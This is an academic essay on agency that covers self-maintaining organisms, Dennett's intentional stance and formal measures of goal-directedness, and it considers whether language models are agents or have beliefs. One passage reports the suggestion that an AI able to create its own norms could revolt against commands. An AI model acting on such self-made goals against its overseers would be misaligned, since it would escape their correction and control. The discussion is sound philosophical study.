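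One could object that bacteria can also stop and restart, since laboratories keep *E. coli* in freezers for years and then revive it. The defender can reply that where *E. coli* normally lives, a cell that stops working soon falls apart, while a robot that stops in a living room does not. That seems right, but it makes precariousness depend on conditions and timescales, since robots also rust eventually. It also suggests that a machine that had to keep rebuilding its own parts would count as an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this, since they regard life as sufficient but not necessary for agency.

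Of the other test cases, the thermostat fails for the same reasons as the vacuum cleaner, while the cat and the four-year-old pass easily. The child depends on her parents for food, but the conception requires self-production, not self-sufficiency. A company has a fair claim to agency because its staff bring in the money that pays them, and it adjusts its prices and products to keep this going. Barandiaran counts human organisations among self-sustaining wholes and governments among the things with real powers of agency. But a company formed to build one bridge and then dissolve would be hard to count as an agent on this conception, because its activity is aimed at finishing the bridge rather than at keeping the company in existence.

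### Where biological norms come from

Self-maintenance is one possible source of norms in biology, and philosophers who favour it explain it in different ways. In *Biological Autonomy* (2015), Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio start from constraints, which are structures that channel a process without being used up by it, as an artery channels blood. An organism has what they call closure of constraints, because its constraints depend on one another for their upkeep. The heart drives blood through the arteries, and the blood feeds the tissues of both. On this account, the heart is supposed to pump because the organisation that maintains it depends on its pumping.

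Barandiaran illustrates the same idea with a model of a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell. Substance A turns into B and some waste, B turns into C and a membrane molecule, and C combines with food to make two molecules of A. The membrane keeps the reactions together and limits how fast food enters. B has to produce membrane molecules quickly enough to replace those that decay, or the cell will burst or disintegrate. This standard for B follows from how the other parts of the cell work rather than from anyone's decision.

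A sceptic will say that these are only conditional facts. The protocell lasts only if B reacts at a certain rate, but a flame also lasts only if it has oxygen, and we don't usually say that anything has gone wrong when a candle goes out. I think the best defence of the organisational account is to claim less. Its norms are only standards of success and failure, with no moral force, and they are worth mentioning where a system has differentiated parts and can correct itself. The account can then treat the flame as a borderline case.

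In a passage that Barandiaran quotes, Denis Walsh distinguishes mechanisms from goal-directed systems by how they respond when conditions change. A mechanism produces a different effect, whereas a goal-directed system uses different means to reach the same goal. For example, a seedling grows a longer stem in the shade than in the sun, and gets light in both cases. In *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015), Walsh describes the conditions an organism meets as affordances, meaning opportunities for its goals or obstacles to them. His approach lets biologists recognise goals without knowing the underlying chemistry. But a thermostat also varies its means, which raises the same question as earlier feedback accounts of purpose, namely whose goal the behaviour shows. Barandiaran answers that in an organism, metabolism produces and selects the means.

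The third candidate is natural selection. Hearts are supposed to pump because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals leave offspring. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha examines biologists' habit of treating an evolved organism as if it were an agent trying to survive and reproduce. We can usually say what each trait is for without mentioning an agent, so he asks when calling the organism an agent explains anything more. He answers that the organism must have unity of purpose, meaning that its traits work together towards a single overall goal. A small bird that feeds less when a hawk is near gives up food for safety, and we can understand this trade-off because food and safety serve the same goal.

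An organism can lack unity of purpose. Some male mice carry a stretch of chromosome that disables sperm lacking it. It therefore reaches most of the male's offspring instead of half, even though it can harm the mice that inherit it. If we described such a mouse as a single agent with one goal, we would miss this conflict inside it. So under Okasha's condition, biologists have to check whether an organism is an agent and can't assume it is one just because it is alive.

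Suppose that lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced a perfect copy of *E. coli*. The copy would have no ancestors, so on the selection view it would have no norms, whereas on the organisational view it would have them as soon as it started to metabolise. Most people probably feel that the copy could starve, which favours the organisational view. Real animals are a harder test, and the selection view handles them better.

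### Bees, salmon and novelists

An animal can seem to act, and act well, without keeping itself in existence. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, its barbed sting catches in the skin, and the bee tears itself open as it pulls away. Pacific salmon stop eating on their way upriver, spawn, and die soon afterwards.

The 2009 definition helps a little, because it requires an agent's behaviour to maintain only some of the processes that make it up. A salmon leaping a waterfall is still keeping itself alive for the time being, but spawning doesn't keep it alive. Mossio, Moreno and Cristian Saborido proposed in 2011 that the self-maintaining organisation can extend across generations, so that reproduction maintains a larger system to which both parents and offspring belong. One could likewise say that the sting maintains the colony. Both proposals keep the link between norms and self-maintenance,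 but the self that benefits is no longer the individual that acts, and the individual's own precarious existence was supposed to make the goal its own. An explanation by selection avoids this difficulty, since dying at the right moment can leave more descendants, or more copies of the same genes in relatives.

Human projects raise the problem in another form. The need to survive does little to explain why people write novels or learn dead languages, and going on hunger strike endangers survival.

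Defenders reply that things other than organisms can also maintain themselves. Barandiaran and colleagues mention habits, social practices and patterns of brain activity. If someone walks by the river every evening, each walk strengthens the habit, and the habit brings about the next walk. Like a cell, the habit exists only through continued activity. It fades if the walker stops for long enough, and a missed evening feels like a lapse. Similarly, a pianist who never plays loses her skill. On this view, a person's habits support one another and form a way of life that she can keep up or lose. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, give the example of writing philosophy. The author struggles over a sentence because he wants to make a good contribution, and he wants that because he takes himself to be a philosopher.

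This extends the view rather than just rescuing it, because it explains why people defend their routines and identities as if something vital were at stake. But the reluctant smoker's habit also maintains itself very effectively, so a pattern's norms don't become hers just because the pattern maintains itself. Defenders can say that smoking conflicts with the rest of her habits, which is plausible if those really are healthier. It is harder to see what they should say about someone who gives up a settled life on principle, because that action breaks up the pattern it came from.

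The extension also implies that a pattern in software might in principle ground goals. If patterns of behaviour can do so without being alive themselves, then being made of cells can't be a requirement.

### The case against agency in language models

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to language models and conclude that these are not agents, or at least not autonomous ones. Their argument runs as follows:

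1. An agent must produce or sustain itself as an individual, have norms of its own, and be the source of its interaction with its environment.
2. A language model does not produce or sustain itself.
3. A language model has no norms of its own.
4. A language model is at best partly the source of its interaction with its environment.
5. Therefore a language model is not an agent.

Each requirement is supposed to be necessary, so a system that fails any one of them would not be an agent. The most natural opponents are functionalists, who define mental capacities by the role that internal states play in linking inputs, other states and outputs, whatever the system is made of. Someone who reads that it will rain and decides to take an umbrella has drawn an inference from information about the world, and a language model can draw the same inference. Luciano Floridi calls language models agents.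 Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that they easily qualify under functionalism, but object that this is too liberal, because not every output is an action.

A functionalist can agree with that and still reject the opening premise, by saying that an output is an action when it results from a goal and information about how to reach it. This definition rules out a pocket calculator's output without appealing to survival. Self-maintenance would then be how agency first arose on Earth, but not part of what agency is. This objection matters most because the rest of the argument depends on the three conditions.

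Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models don't produce themselves, because people build, run and repair them. It is also unclear whether the system would be the text going in, the fixed series of calculations that transforms it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is calculating. Because a trained model keeps no record of its work except the text that goes back in, they compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

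The comparison seems to me to help the functionalist. The man in the film is clearly an agent, and Barandiaran and Almendros themselves describe him as using his notes to regain his agency. If notes can do that for him, a functionalist will say, then a model together with its stored text and tools can be a single system whose past acts shape its later ones. Barandiaran and Almendros could correctly answer that the man also has a living body. But then their objection depends on the body rather than on memory, and they still have to explain what self-production contributes to his conduct that a functional description leaves out.

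On norms, they argue that training adjusts a model to reduce an error that people have defined, and that a model faces no risk of falling apart if it performs badly. The functionalist's best reply is that human goals also come from outside. People get their appetites from evolution and much of the rest from parents and teachers. Facal reports that Jeff Sebo warned at the May 2026 symposium against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who are also shaped by their biology and upbringing.

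So the origin of a goal can't settle whether it is intrinsic. Barandiaran and colleagues had already allowed for this in 2009, when they held that a social norm can become a person's own if she takes it up and her success or failure has some effect on her. For example, a four-year-old first brushes her teeth because her father insists, and later feels that something is wrong if she hasn't. Training a model is a little like this, since its errors change it. But after training, the model stays the same whether the user's train booking succeeds or fails. I think this is the strongest point in the argument for a model whose parameters no longer change.

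Barandiaran and Almendros also offer as evidence the claim that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless prompted. That claim is no longer safe, because DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that one of its models had learned during training to stop partway through a problem and reconsider its earlier steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro, however, noticed a problem in the block-building test and did nothing about it. The biological conception concerns whether a system has something at stake in an error, which is separate from whether it notices the error.

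The claim about the source of interaction is the weakest, and Barandiaran and Almendros hedge it. They describe a model as reacting to a prompt and following a fixed, though probabilistic, path to its next output. They grant that memory, planning and tools partly change this, because the model's own outputs then affect what it responds to next. In the Lyon example, the model's search request determined which trains it read about. A fixed path also can't be disqualifying by itself. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that human agency also looks like a collection of dumb probabilistic processes when described at the level of neurons, and that what counts is how the processes are organised.

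The argument is therefore fairly convincing to anyone who accepts the three conditions, but it gives a functionalist little reason to accept them. The two sides could agree on nearly everything that a language model does. Barandiaran and Almendros say that if "autonomous agent" just means an automatic system that efficiently carries out a series of tasks, language models with suitable extensions may already qualify. They call the models "interlocutor automata". In their account, the purposes of the people who wrote the training text have left a structure in what the models produce, so the models' goals are derived from those purposes. When a model reasons in writing and then follows its own text, its goals are one step further removed from them.

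Neither author rules out digital agency for good. The 2025 journal version of *Transforming Agency* allows that new forms of agency may emerge from very large digital systems, but only with the right organisation. In his article on emergence, accepted in January 2026, Barandiaran traces the most basic agency to self-maintaining chemical networks and says that robots can't serve as a starting point for explaining it. That fits his earlier view, since agency could also occur in systems that don't serve as the starting point. At the 2026 symposium, where he also spoke, Clémence Bergerot applied the same three conditions to reinforcement learning and reached a more graded conclusion. According to Facal, she found rudimentary forms of all three in systems that learn from rewards, though designers had set those systems' goals and boundaries.

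Barandiaran and Almendros also suggest that the lack of intrinsic goals may be a safety feature. A system that could create its own norms could still accept commands and adopt other people's norms, but it could also revolt.

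## Agency under the intentional stance

Barandiaran and Almendros disagree with functionalists about what has to go on inside a system for it to be an agent. Daniel Dennett instead asked when treating a system as an agent helps us predict what it will do. His essay *True Believers* (1981) set out three strategies for prediction and became a central chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987).

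### Predicting a chess program

Someone who adopts the physical stance finds out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. Cooks do this roughly when they judge what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who adopts the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes the thing will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, but they would have to return to the physical stance if the clock had been filled with liquid helium. Dennett also takes the design stance towards hearts and flowers, since he regards evolution as a source of design.

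Someone taking the intentional stance first decides to treat a thing as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. Finally, they predict that it will act to satisfy those desires based on those beliefs.

Suppose a woman is playing against a chess program and leaves a knight where the program's rook can take it. She assumes that the program knows the rules and the position of the pieces, and that it wants to win and therefore to keep its rook. If it would lose its rook a few moves after taking the knight, she predicts that it will leave the knight alone. From the design stance, she would have to read the code and work through its calculations, and from the physical stance, she would have to follow the currents in the chip. The intentional stance is much quicker, and it works for any competent program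 on any computer.

The intentional stance is also less exact. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are reasonable, and the intentional stance often can't predict which of those the program will make. Its predictions also depend on the program playing reasonably well. A program that looks only one move ahead will take the knight, and the woman can then say that it didn't see the danger. If the program crashes, no belief or desire will explain what happened, and she needs the design or physical stance.

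These steps depend largely on what a system "ought" to believe and desire. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to ascribe all the truths relevant to the system's interests that its experience has made available. If a man watched someone load a gun, we assume he knows it is loaded. We ascribe a false belief only with a special explanation, such as that a trusted friend lied to him. For desires, we start with basic ones such as survival, food and comfort, and add desires for whatever the system believes will help it get them. Language lets us ascribe much more specific desires, since we could hardly ascribe a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette to a creature that couldn't order one.

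### What counts as an intentional system

For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance. An object is not an intentional system if the stance gives us no predictive power that we lacked before, so the definition includes less than it may seem to. Dennett's example is the lectern in a lecture room. One could treat it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew that it would, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit.

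That answer raises another worry, which Dennett credits to Robert Nozick. Engineers don't need to think of a thermostat as having beliefs, because they understand its mechanism. Martians with a perfect command of physics might not need to think of us as having beliefs either, because they could predict even the stock market by calculating the movements of particles. If usefulness to the predictor is what matters, we would have beliefs for one another but not for the Martians.

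Dennett replies that such Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares by telephone, and correctly predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. He could have placed the same order through countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. The Martians can calculate what would follow from each set of movements, but unless they see what the movements have in common, they don't understand why the effect would be the same.

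Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They overhear a woman on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home for dinner and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian gets the same result by calculating everything that happens on the road, including a collision the driver narrowly avoids. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian. This seems a good reply to the claim that beliefs exist only for predictors with limited abilities. It doesn't show that beliefs are more than patterns in behaviour, but Dennett doesn't think they are.

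The thermostat barely qualifies. One can ascribe to it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but even these are too generous, because nothing in the mechanism is specifically about heat. With a different sensor and switch, it could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett then imagines engineers giving it eyes that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography to work out that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also learns to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do and makes it more natural to say that its beliefs are about this room and its temperature. Dennett sees no point in the series at which real belief begins.

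The intentional stance is only a little more useful for *E. coli* than for the thermostat. We can predict that the bacterium will drift towards food by saying that it wants food, but the rule "tumble less when conditions improve" is almost as short and also predicts that it will swim towards useless chemicals that resemble food. The stance is much more useful for a cat. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* attributes the difference to the many ways an animal seeks food, in response to many kinds of sensory input. The bending strip explains everything a thermostat does, but no single chemical explanation is likely to cover all of an animal's food-seeking and nothing else, so the desire for food unites behaviour that physiology would explain separately.

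The four-year-old clearly qualifies, and because she can talk, her parents can ascribe quite specific wishes to her. Companies also qualify. An analyst can often use what a company knows about a rival and what it wants to earn to predict that it will cut its prices, without knowing who works there. A language model agent qualifies to the extent that such predictions succeed. In the Lyon example, anyone who ascribed to the system a desire to book a suitable train and a belief that the user had an appointment would have expected it to try a later train.

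### Real patterns

Dennett's reply to Nozick depends on there being a pattern for the Martians to miss. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains what makes a pattern real with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. Dennett's program filled each row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which gives five black squares. It also added random noise, more to some pictures than to others.

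One can transmit any such picture by stating the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the picture has little noise, stating the rule and then listing the exceptions is shorter. Ten bits are enough to identify any of the 900 dots, so if nine dots are wrong, the list takes 90 bits, and the rule adds only a few more. The noisiest picture has so many exceptions that using the rule saves nothing. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing every detail, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Giving each picture a short name wouldn't help, because a code with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names up to 900 bits long.

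Dennett's second example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is played on a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square with exactly three neighbours that are on will be on, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and every other square goes off. This rule is the whole physics of this world, and anyone who applies it can predict everything that happens there perfectly. But some groups of squares behave like objects, such as the "glider", a group of five squares that travels diagonally across the grid. Mathematicians have proved that gliders and similar shapes could be used to build a general-purpose computer, which could play chess.

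Someone who realised that a huge cloud of flickering squares was playing chess could often predict what it would do by looking for a good move, rather than calculating the states of trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction could fail, since the program may play badly or a stray glider may break the computer. But the pattern exists even if nobody notices it, in a world with only one physical law and nothing hidden.

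Dennett's criterion partly answers the charge that agency depends on the observer. Abel and colleagues observed that any behaviour fits some goal, but Dennett also requires the goal to make the behaviour shorter to describe or easier to predict. Astrologers also find elaborate patterns in people's lives, but Dennett remarks that people have got rich only by selling those patterns, never by betting on them.

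The observer still has some choice between interpretations. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman, Ella. They agree about most things but sometimes make different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. Each treats his own failures as noise. Suppose that over the years both do much better than chance, and neither can improve his interpretation by learning from the other's successes. Dennett holds that there may then be no further fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs. Whether an interpretation works is therefore an objective matter, but two conflicting interpretations may both work, and then the choice between them depends on what the observer wants.

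Many philosophers think that having beliefs takes more than this. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if they correspond to sentences in a language of thought, written somehow in the brain. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. No one will find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but physicists have good reason to refer to it. They have no such reason to refer to the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock Dennett has ever lost, although that point is equally well defined. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist this view is and proposes a stricter test, on which a system really has a pattern if a short program can translate its physical states into the pattern. That would exclude interpretations in which the pattern comes from the translation rather than from the system.

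### Look-up tables, puppets and thirsty lawns

If being predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to having beliefs, then how a system produces its behaviour can't affect whether it has them. Ned Block attacked this idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Their machine searches the list for a conversation that begins exactly as the present one has, and gives the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

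Defenders of Dennett often reply that nobody could build the machine. With only ten sensible remarks at each of 100 turns, the list would contain 10<sup>100</sup> conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that converses well must therefore work more efficiently. Dennett similarly argues that the brain, being finite and compact, must have efficient, general principles of representation. He concludes that his criterion severely limits what can happen inside a system that satisfies it.

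That is a good reason to trust the intentional stance in practice. But Block's machine only has to be conceivable to be a counterexample, because Dennett's claim is about what having beliefs consists in. A defender can accept that the machine has beliefs, which few people find plausible, or say that we are interpreting its programmers rather than the machine, just as we interpret the writer when we read a letter. The second reply seems better, but it makes a system's history matter as well as its behaviour.

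In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke imagines a human body controlled by radio from a computer on Mars. The Martians have supplied the computer with a vast list of what a typical human would do in every situation. The body behaves just like a person, but it seems wrong to say that it believes anything. One can reply that the agent is the body together with its controller. Distance alone shouldn't matter. In Dennett's story *Where Am I?* (1978), he walks about while his brain sits in a tank in another city, and there is still clearly an agent. But Peacocke's controller uses a list like Block's, so anyone who counts the controller as part of the agent still has to deal with Block's objection.

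John Searle objected that words like "thirsty" do not mean the same thing in every use. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he contrasted a thirsty man with a lawn that we call thirsty because it needs water. The man has a real intentional state, whereas the lawn only behaves as if it had one. If we ignore this distinction, Searle argued, we would have to say that water running downhill is trying to reach the bottom and cleverly finding the easiest route.

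Dennett can exclude the water in the same way as the lectern, since physics predicts its course at least as easily. But in *True Believers*, he reports an electrician's explanation that lightning always wants the best path to the ground, and he grants that the intentional stance works there "at least a little bit". He and Searle disagree more deeply about people. Searle thought that our thoughts have their meaning intrinsically, whereas words and machines get theirs from us. Dennett denied that anything has intrinsic meaning. In another chapter of *The Intentional Stance*, he described a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. If its owner moves it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight, the state that used to mean "quarter" comes to mean the local coin, because detecting that coin is now the state's function. Dennett thought that evolution gives our inner states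 their functions in much the same way. Someone who is sure that her thirst is about water, whatever its history, will not accept this, and neither side has an argument that the other has to accept.

### Success as evidence of agency

Christian List keeps Dennett's method but drops the definition that causes most of this trouble. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he argues that agency is a real capacity, and that a good intentional explanation is evidence that a system has it. He compares such an explanation to a driving licence, which is good evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes her able to. The evidence is strongest when the explanation is indispensable, meaning that we can't adequately explain the system's behaviour without it. Physicists have similar grounds for believing in gravity, which they need to explain how objects move.

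List's version handles Block's machine better because evidence can mislead. After an hour's conversation, we would have good reason to think the machine was an agent, but if we then opened it and found the list, we would have reason to change our minds. But a realist has to say what the evidence is evidence of. List defines an intentional agent as something that can act towards goals on the basis of intentional states, with beliefs as representations of how things are and desires as representations or rankings of how they are to be. This definition brings back the problem of deciding when an inner state represents something, which Dennett had hoped to settle by looking at how well the interpretation succeeds.

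List also replies to the objection that a computer is only a mechanism. A person is also a system of neurons and chemical reactions, and a doctor may need to describe her that way, but it can still be true that she votes as she does because of what she believes. Similarly, engineers describe the same computer as electrical circuits or as a word processor, depending on their purpose. If the most informative explanation of a system's behaviour refers to its goals, a lower-level explanation doesn't undermine it. List applies this argument to free will, and agency is only the first of his conditions for it.

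### Two ways to calculate it

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a problem of probability. They describe a "device" by a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal, together with the assumption that it usually takes one of the best actions for reaching that goal. An observer works out how probable the observed behaviour would be on each kind of description, averaging over many possible rules and many possible goals. If she starts with no preference between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives

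$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where *M<sub>g</sub>* is the probability of the behaviour on the goal-based descriptions and *M<sub>d</sub>* is its probability on the input-output descriptions. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, for example, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.75.

The method gives sensible results for Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the temperature is too low, start heating" is about as simple as the goal of keeping the temperature near the setting. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, contains a neural network that can play well without looking ahead. A full list of the network's parameters would be enormous and uninformative, but one can state its goal in a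 few words.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle might be heading for one of the balloons, or it might be following a fixed rule, such as keeping to the walls, that depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it. Their method allows an agent to change its goal, provided it does so rarely. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out, however, that they tried it only in small grid worlds.

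Orseau and colleagues also found a difficulty similar to the one about the Martians. Suppose an observer prefers shorter descriptions but ignores calculation time. She can turn any description of an agent into a description of a device by adding a program that works out the best actions. This program has a fixed length, which limits how strongly any behaviour can favour the agent description. To avoid this, Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting calculation time. The advantage of the intentional stance then depends partly on the limits of whoever is using it, as Nozick objected.

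In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) give a score instead of a probability. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, and cheese is equally likely to be in either one. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes to it with probability 0.8.

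The researchers don't assume that the mouse is perfectly rational. For each level of success, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the prediction contains no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of skill. They then choose the level that best fits the mouse, which here is 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual choice, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

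$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because avoiding it every time is just as unlikely to happen by chance. A system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect.

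A clockwork mouse that always goes right gets the cheese half the time. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but its score for the goal of getting cheese is 0. For the goal of being on the right, the same formula gives 0.69. So the score depends on which goal we test, and it doesn't rule out the trivial goals that caused problems for earlier accounts. Orseau and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they compare the goal with a simple rule such as "always go right" instead of with random guessing. Their approach is closer to Dennett's view that the intentional stance must let us learn something we couldn't easily learn in another way.

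Some researchers in the same tradition doubt that any such method can divide systems into agents and non-agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the intentional stance as optional and holds that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. Dennett would agree that there are many interpretations, but would add that some predict much better than others.

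### The habit of seeing agents

People often adopt the intentional stance without asking whether it will help them predict anything. In a 1944 study, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked a first group of 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living beings, usually people, who fought, chased each other or hid.

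The students were not necessarily making a mistake. Heider and Simmel had planned the movements, and someone who thinks that the large triangle is chasing the small one may well predict the next few seconds correctly. But the shapes have no influence on what they do next. The pattern in their movements comes from the film-makers, much as the good sense of Block's machine comes from its programmers.

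Serena Marchesi and colleagues studied the same habit with a humanoid robot in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019). They showed 106 people more than thirty short picture stories about iCub, a robot the size of a small child. Each story came with two explanations of what the robot was doing, one in terms of its mechanism and one in terms of its mind, and participants moved a slider towards the one they preferred. The average score was about 41 on a scale from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental), so participants leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations, though they preferred mental ones for some stories.

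The two studies asked participants for different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Heider and Simmel let people describe a film in their own words, whereas Marchesi and colleagues offered them a mechanical explanation alongside a mental one. People who have no other explanation ready may talk about beliefs and desires just because that language is familiar. Neither study tested whether the participants' descriptions helped them predict anything, as Dennett's criterion requires. A robot's face may lead people to take the intentional stance even if it doesn't help them predict what the robot will do. The stance does help predict what a company will do, even though a company has no face.

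### Whether language models have beliefs and desires

People are more inclined to take the intentional stance toward language models than toward robots, because language models talk. Language models have revived the debate about interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be open to a good interpretation in those terms. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) give an interpretationist account of what ChatGPT wants, but Anandi Hattiangadi (2026) denies that language models have beliefs or desires.

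An interpretationist attributes to a system whichever beliefs and desires, if any, would best predict what it does. Suppose a user asks a chatbot "What is the capital of Peru?" It answers "Lima", and if the user adds that she is asking for a small child, it will probably explain what a capital is. A desire to help the user, together with beliefs about Peru and about children, predicts this better than a desire to continue the text in a typical way. The second desire might seem plausible because developers first train a model to predict the next piece of a text, but in many texts, such as quizzes, another question comes next.

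Critics reply that such beliefs are not stable. List mentions the objection that a model may give inconsistent answers to different users, or to the same question in different words. On this view, its output reflects statistical patterns in the training text rather than settled opinions, a criticism Emily Bender and colleagues made famous in 2021 with the phrase "stochastic parrot". An interpretationist can tolerate some inconsistency, since people are inconsistent too. Dennett held that when someone is deceiving himself, there may be no fact about exactly what he believes. But if small changes of wording often reversed a model's answers on some subject, ascribing beliefs to it would no longer help us predict those answers, and by Dennett's criterion it would have no beliefs about that subject.

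So there are two ways to reach Hattiangadi's conclusion. One is to accept the criterion and argue that language models fail it. That argument depends on how the models behave, so it may be right about one model and wrong about its successor. The other is to reject the criterion, as Block and Searle did, and hold that even perfect predictive success wouldn't show that a model believes anything. Better models wouldn't affect that argument, but anyone who uses it has to say what else belief requires and why people meet that requirement.

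List is more sympathetic to the models, drawing on work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. They grant that training only rewards a model for producing the right text, but argue that an accurate picture of the world may help it do so, as it would help someone explaining how to get from Prague to Toronto. Whether a model has such a picture is therefore largely an empirical question. List also cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found parts of a model's internal activity that reliably encoded the locations of places and the dates of events.

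This kind of evidence should matter a lot to List, because he treats agency as a capacity that underlies behaviour. But a belief is supposed to guide what its owner does, and a model may contain information without clearly using it, as with the grid that Arghal and colleagues reconstructed. The case for beliefs would be stronger if researchers could change what a model represents, for example by moving a city on its internal map, and the model then gave directions to the new location.

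## Rational agency as acting for reasons

To act for a reason, an agent must act on its beliefs and desires, not merely have them. A woman may want stamps and know that the corner shop sells them, but go there only for milk. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson both held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason, but they disagreed about what connects the reason with the action.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

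In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe described intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in a special sense, where the person asking wants the agent's reason and not just a cause. A man who says he jumped because a bang startled him gives only a cause, but if he says he wanted to see over a wall, he gives a reason. If he answers "for no particular reason", he still accepts the question. If he answers that he didn't know he was doing it, he rejects the question, and the action was not intentional.

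In Anscombe's best-known example, as retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a man is moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he answers that he is operating a pump. Asked further why-questions, he answers that he is pumping poisoned water, that he wants to kill the people in the house, and that he wants to do so to bring about world peace. Each answer gives the purpose of what came before it, and most also describe more broadly what he is doing now. If the pump is squeaking in time with a tune and he hasn't noticed, he is not beating time intentionally.

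In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. Davidson treats this as one event with several descriptions. It is intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under the description "alerting the burglar". Alerting the burglar is still something the man did, because the same event was intentional under another description. If he had fallen against the switch in a faint, the event would not have been intentional under any description, and he would not have acted at all.

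Anscombe and Davidson both treat intentional action as the basic kind of action, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception of action. This conception leaves open how a reason explains what someone does.

Anscombe also thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it. Davidson answered with the example of a man who presses hard on his pen, hoping to make ten carbon copies at once. He may doubt that the tenth copy is legible, but if it is, he has made it intentionally. Anscombe's followers can say that he knows he is writing and pressing hard. That seems true, but then his knowledge doesn't extend to everything he does intentionally.

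### Reasons as causes

In 1963, Davidson proposed that a person's reason for an action consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He would also like a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but Larry goes for the haircut. According to Davidson, this is because only the desire for a haircut and its matching belief cause him to go. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes has to explain in some other way why the haircut, rather than the soda, is his reason for going.

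Some philosophers have tried to identify the reason a person acted on by asking what the person would have done in other circumstances. Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it had it been healthy and bland, but not had it been delicious and unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. On this view, what she would have done depends on the purpose of her action, not on causes inside her. The test is a good one, but a causal theorist can accept it too, and can readily explain why Mary would have behaved differently.

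According to the causal theory of action, an action is intentional if the right mental states cause it in the right way. One can accept the standard conception and reject this theory, as many of Anscombe's followers do. Most causal theorists now include intentions among the causes, along with desires and beliefs. Michael Bratman pointed out that a person can want clean teeth, believe that only a dentist can clean them, and still stay at home until she forms an intention to go.

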